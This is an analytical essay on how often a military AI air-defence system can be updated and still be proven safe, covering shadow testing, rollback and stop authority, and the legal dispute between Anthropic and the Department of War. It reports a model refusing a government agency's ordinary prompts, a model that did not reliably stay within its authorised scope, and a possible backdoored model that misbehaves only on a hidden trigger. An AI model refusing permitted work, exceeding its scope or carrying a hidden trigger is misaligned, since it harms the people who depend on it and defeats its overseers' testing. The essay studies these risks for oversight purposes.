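In ordinary software, a programmer who changes one function can usually trace the others that depend on it, although the programmers who improved Patriot's clock apparently missed some. Tracing the effects of a change is much harder in a learned model, because training adjusts an enormous set of numbers and the same numbers contribute to many different decisions. Suppose engineers retrain the airfield system to recognise a new enemy drone with long, straight wings. The system learns to recognise the drone well, but becomes slightly more likely to mistake a training aircraft with similar wings for one. The engineers may not think to test for this, because they didn't mean to change how the system treats training aircraft.

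Compressing a model to run on a smaller machine can unintentionally change its behaviour, as happened with the language models in *WARBENCH*. A unit that had tested only the full model would know little about how the compressed version in its vehicle behaves.

Versions can also differ in what they refuse to do. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) says this happened because the agency did not have Claude Gov, the version for national security users. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

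A public release is weak proof that a model is fit for military use, although the department's 30-day target for new commercial models starts on the day of release. Millions of users will find the common faults in how a model writes letters and computer code, but they won't test it on data from jammed sensors or intercepted communications. The military may also receive a different version from the one the public uses.

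Whether a model is released also depends on the company's own standards. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This protected OpenAI's customers, including any in the military. But another company with the same results might have released the model, and the 30-day target would then have applied to that model.

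### What a monthly replacement leaves time to prove

Each new version resets the count of failure-free trials to zero unless engineers can show that it is equivalent to the old one. The table shows what engineers can prove about a version if it runs in shadow operation at the ten airfields, without errors, until the next version arrives.

| Time between versions | Failure-free exposures | Error rate supported | Friendly aircraft destroyed a month at that rate |
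|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 7,000 | About 1 in 2,300 | 13 |
| A month | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 |
| Three months | 90,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 |
| Six months | 180,000 | 1 in 60,000 | 0.5 |

If the system is replaced every month, evidence from the airfields can show at best that its error rate is no more than three times the break-even rate, even if every version were excellent.

Several versions can monitor the same traffic at once, so long tests are compatible with frequent updates. If the January, February and March versions all run in shadow operation together, each can enter service after 90 days and the airfields will still get a new version every month. The airfields will always be three months behind the newest software, which is a serious drawback if the enemy changes its drones every few weeks.

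Replaying old recordings is faster because engineers don't have to wait for another aircraft. If the airfields saved the raw radar and camera data from the first 89,871 exposures, engineers can feed all of it to the new version. This is a good test if nobody used those recordings to train the new version. It becomes less reliable as engineers reuse the recordings, because a version that passes after several others have failed may just happen to suit them. A replay also can't show what the radar would have detected if the new version had pointed it somewhere else.

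Comparing the two versions' decisions sounds like another shortcut. The new version can't be wrong more often than the old one was, plus the occasions on which only the new one is wrong:

new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of new mistakes.

Showing that an update causes new mistakes less than once in 30,000 exposures takes 89,871 exposures without a new mistake, the same number as testing the new version from scratch. Adding that limit to the old version's limit of 1 in 30,000 shows only that the new version makes mistakes less than once in 15,000 exposures.

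Engineers can save much more time by showing that an update did not affect the dangerous part of the system. If the update changes only the map on the operator's screen, and the files that control when the weapon fires are identical and receive the same inputs, the earlier software trials are still valid. The operators may need a new test, since a different map could change how many errors they catch. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, tells developers to build software from parts that they can change independently. Its stated purpose is to speed up change, but the design would also preserve the evidence from earlier tests.

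The airfields could also let the system fire only when both the old and new versions would. The system then couldn't fire at a friendly aircraft unless the old version would have, so all 89,871 trials still count. But it would also ignore any drone the old version can't recognise, and recognising those drones may have been the reason for the update.

### An update, step by step

For a change to the part that decides when to fire, the airfields could do the following:

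1. *Freeze the old version.* Engineers keep an exact copy of the model, its settings and the software around it, ready to reinstall. If the model runs on a company's servers, the contract has to keep the old version available.
2. *Run regression tests.* Engineers repeat the tests that the old version passed, including the approaches by aircraft with dead transponders. They add a test for every mistake that units have found since.
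3. *Compare both versions in shadow operation.* The old version stays in control while the new one only records its decisions. Reviewers examine every case in which the two disagree.
4. *Release to a few units.* One airfield switches to the new version and keeps its gun crews ready.
5. *Set a limit for going back.* Before the release, the commander decides which results will bring back the old version and who will reinstall it.

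In the third step, reviewers should look at which objects the versions disagree about, as well as which version is right more often. Suppose they disagree about 12 objects in a month. The new version correctly identifies nine drones that the old one missed, but it would have fired at three friendly helicopters. The new version is right more often, but three wrong decisions in 30,000 exposures suggest an error rate of about 1 in 10,000, so the airfields should reject it.

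The fourth step limits the damage from a bad version but provides little evidence that a version is good. A version that fires wrongly once in 3,000 exposures would destroy, on average, about one friendly aircraft a month at a single airfield, but there is a 37 per cent chance that it would make no mistakes there in a given month.

The limit in the fifth step can be strict if the old version is kept ready for use. Suppose the commander restores the old version after one wrong engagement. At ten airfields, the bad version would last about three days on average. A good version that errs once in 100,000 exposures would have about a 26 per cent chance of triggering the limit in any month, but withdrawing it would lose the airfields only the extra protection it gave over an adequate old version. If they had deleted the old version, withdrawing the new one would leave them with no protection, and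 the commander would be tempted to wait for a second wrong engagement.

The Department of War requires developers to address rollback (returning to an earlier version) when they test software. It also wants them to treat testing as continuous rather than as a "final gate". For a launcher, someone should still have to decide that a version has passed before the launcher can fire with it.

Occasionally the old version is no longer worth keeping, for instance because it doesn't stop the enemy's new drones. Waiting 90 days could then lead to more aircraft losses than updating hastily. The commander could shorten the shadow operation and use the new version only during drone warnings, which would cut its exposures to a tenth of the usual number.

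### What monitoring has to record

*Accelerated Mission Software* makes some of this record-keeping compulsory. The department's organisations must set measurable performance benchmarks for each AI capability, verify them before deployment and monitor them continuously during operation. Developers must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security, and developers remain fully accountable for code that AI wrote. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) notes that this could leave staff answerable if something goes wrong.

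These are useful rules, particularly the record of versions, since nobody can connect a fault to an update without knowing which version was running. But the requirement applies to AI that helped to write or test software, and less clearly to a model inside a fielded weapon. The paragraph on benchmarks also sets no level at which falling performance requires a new test or a withdrawal. Developers must notify "appropriate stakeholders" if they detect bias, but the paragraph has no similar rule for a drop in benchmark performance. Organisations can also request exceptions to the instruction.

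Benchmarks mostly measure behaviour, and a commander also needs to know about outcomes. At the airfields, staff would have to record at least this:

| What to record | A gap it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The version in use, its settings and how long it has run | Errors begin on the day of an update |
| What the system detected, how certain it was and what the object really was | It becomes less certain about ordinary friendly aircraft |
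| What the operator did, and how quickly | Operators accept every decision, or ignore half the alerts |
| The commander's order in force at the time | The system saves missiles for a day when no aircraft will be left |
| Flights on time, aircraft lost and where wreckage fell | The system hits nine drones in ten, but flying has almost stopped |

The last gap could arise if pilots are so afraid of the system that they wait on the ground whenever it is armed. The software's log would still show excellent results for the month. To notice the problem, someone has to compare the log with the flight schedule and check both against the commander's order, which was about flying.

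The log also omits every drone that the system failed to detect, so staff need reports from gun crews and records of damage. A planning tool needs a similar check, such as a review of each strike by people who did not recommend the target.

Wrong engagements are too rare to give much warning. If an update triples the rate from 1 in 100,000 exposures to about 1 in 33,000, the airfields will go from losing one aircraft every three months or so to losing nearly one a month, and staff may need many months to be sure that the rate has changed. Near misses are more common. If the system comes close to firing at a friendly aircraft once in 1,000 exposures, the airfields will record about seven cases a week. If an update triples that to 21, staff should notice within a week or two. Counting near misses only helps if they have the same causes as wrong engagements, which engineers can check by examining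 a few of each.

### Who can order a stop

An operator can stop one engagement, and an airfield commander can switch off one launcher. If their shared software has a fault, someone needs to be able to switch off all ten launchers. In NSPM-11, the White House holds commanders and agency heads accountable for keeping AI within civil liberties and privacy law. That doesn't establish whom a lieutenant should call about the other nine launchers if she sees one fire at a helicopter at night.

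A sensible rule would let any officer on duty stop the system at every airfield but allow only a named officer to restart it. This will cause some unnecessary stops, but the expected losses from them are fairly small. The system saves one aircraft a month, so switching it off for a day loses a thirtieth of an aircraft on average. A bad version that errs once in 3,000 exposures destroys a third of an aircraft a day. Stopping for a day to investigate is worthwhile if there is more than a one in ten chance that the version is that bad. If the threat is five times as great, the chance has to be more than one in two. During a raid, it may be better to switch from automatic fire to requiring the operator's approval for each shot.

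Withdrawing a system for good is harder, because people have organised their work around it. American forces used Claude in the attack on Iran despite the ban on it. The airfields could run one shift a month with the system off, so that the gun crews stay in practice and withdrawal remains possible.

### The limits Anthropic set

A company that supplies a model can restrict its use by contract, train it to refuse some requests, or send a changed version. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over contractual limits, but the government's case in court later relied largely on refusals and updates.

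In autumn 2025, during discussions about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January, Hegseth ordered similar wording, "any lawful use", for all the department's AI services contracts. Anthropic had already allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It agreed to drop most of the remaining limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

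Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, quote Anthropic's view that current frontier models are not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons". Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that the proposed limits were based on knowledge of how the models fail and were not meant to second-guess military operations. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

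Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. According to a law firm's summary, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government later told the appeals court that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The government's evidence included the prompts that Claude had refused at one agency. The government also said Anthropic had claimed that a potential military operation would violate Claude's terms of use. This account is hard to reconcile with Amodei's public statement that the company had never objected to particular operations.

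The department has a good point about vetoes, because a commander can't negotiate terms of use during a raid. But "any lawful use" settles only what the contract permits, and a lawful use may be a task at which the model fails one time in ten. A supplier's restriction is a crude warning that the product is unfit for some use. Without that warning, the department has to find the weakness itself. The department could ask each supplier where it expects its model to fail and add those cases to the tests. This would help more with the dispute about weapons than with the one about surveillance, which was also about rights.

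### Where the case stands

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which he did under two separate laws. Three days earlier, Hegseth had threatened either to do this or to use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without limits.

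On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the designation under one of the laws was illegal. It found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied the company a fair process. The court agreed that the department may choose whichever supplier it likes.

The California court also found that Anthropic has no access to Claude Gov once it is deployed and can't directly see how the department uses it. Its usage policy is a contract that it has no technical means to enforce. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door, and conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

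On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the appeals court decided that this law, unlike the one at issue in the California case, does not require a malicious motive.

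On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials support the request. They argue that the Pentagon decided first and found its reasons afterwards, and warn that companies will avoid adding safeguards if the department can punish them for it. On 18 November, the government opposed the request, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. It is unconfirmed whether the court has decided since. While the September ruling stands, the department can remove Anthropic's products from its systems, and contractors may have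 to report where they use them and stop if told to.

Every AI supplier can train its models and send updates, so if that ability makes one company a risk, it makes all of them risks. The update procedure removes much of this risk, because a new version can't replace the old one until the department has tested and installed it. The procedure protects less well against deliberate sabotage, because someone could train a model to misbehave only when it receives a signal that no tester would think to include. The California court found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would do this.

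### What suppliers may no longer do

The White House's NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no supplier can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen and Horowitz summarise this as a ban on "kill switches". They say it settles who controls a deployed system, which they distinguish from what the system may lawfully do.

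The ban on unapproved changes is good for testing, because an unannounced update could invalidate months of test evidence. But the White House does not define "materially". A company might consider a small retraining immaterial even though it has doubled the rate of an error that happens once in 50,000 exposures. For a weapon, it would be safer to treat any change to the files that influence a decision to fire as material. An official could also approve an update without any testing, after reading a one-page description of it.

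The supplier may be the first to discover a dangerous fault, perhaps because the same model has failed for another customer. A drawback of the ban on switching systems off is that the supplier would then have to persuade the government to act. The Department of War requires suppliers to report critical or actively exploited vulnerabilities within a set time, but a tendency to mistake training aircraft for drones may not count as one. The contract for the airfield system could require the company to report such faults within an hour to the officer who can stop all ten launchers.
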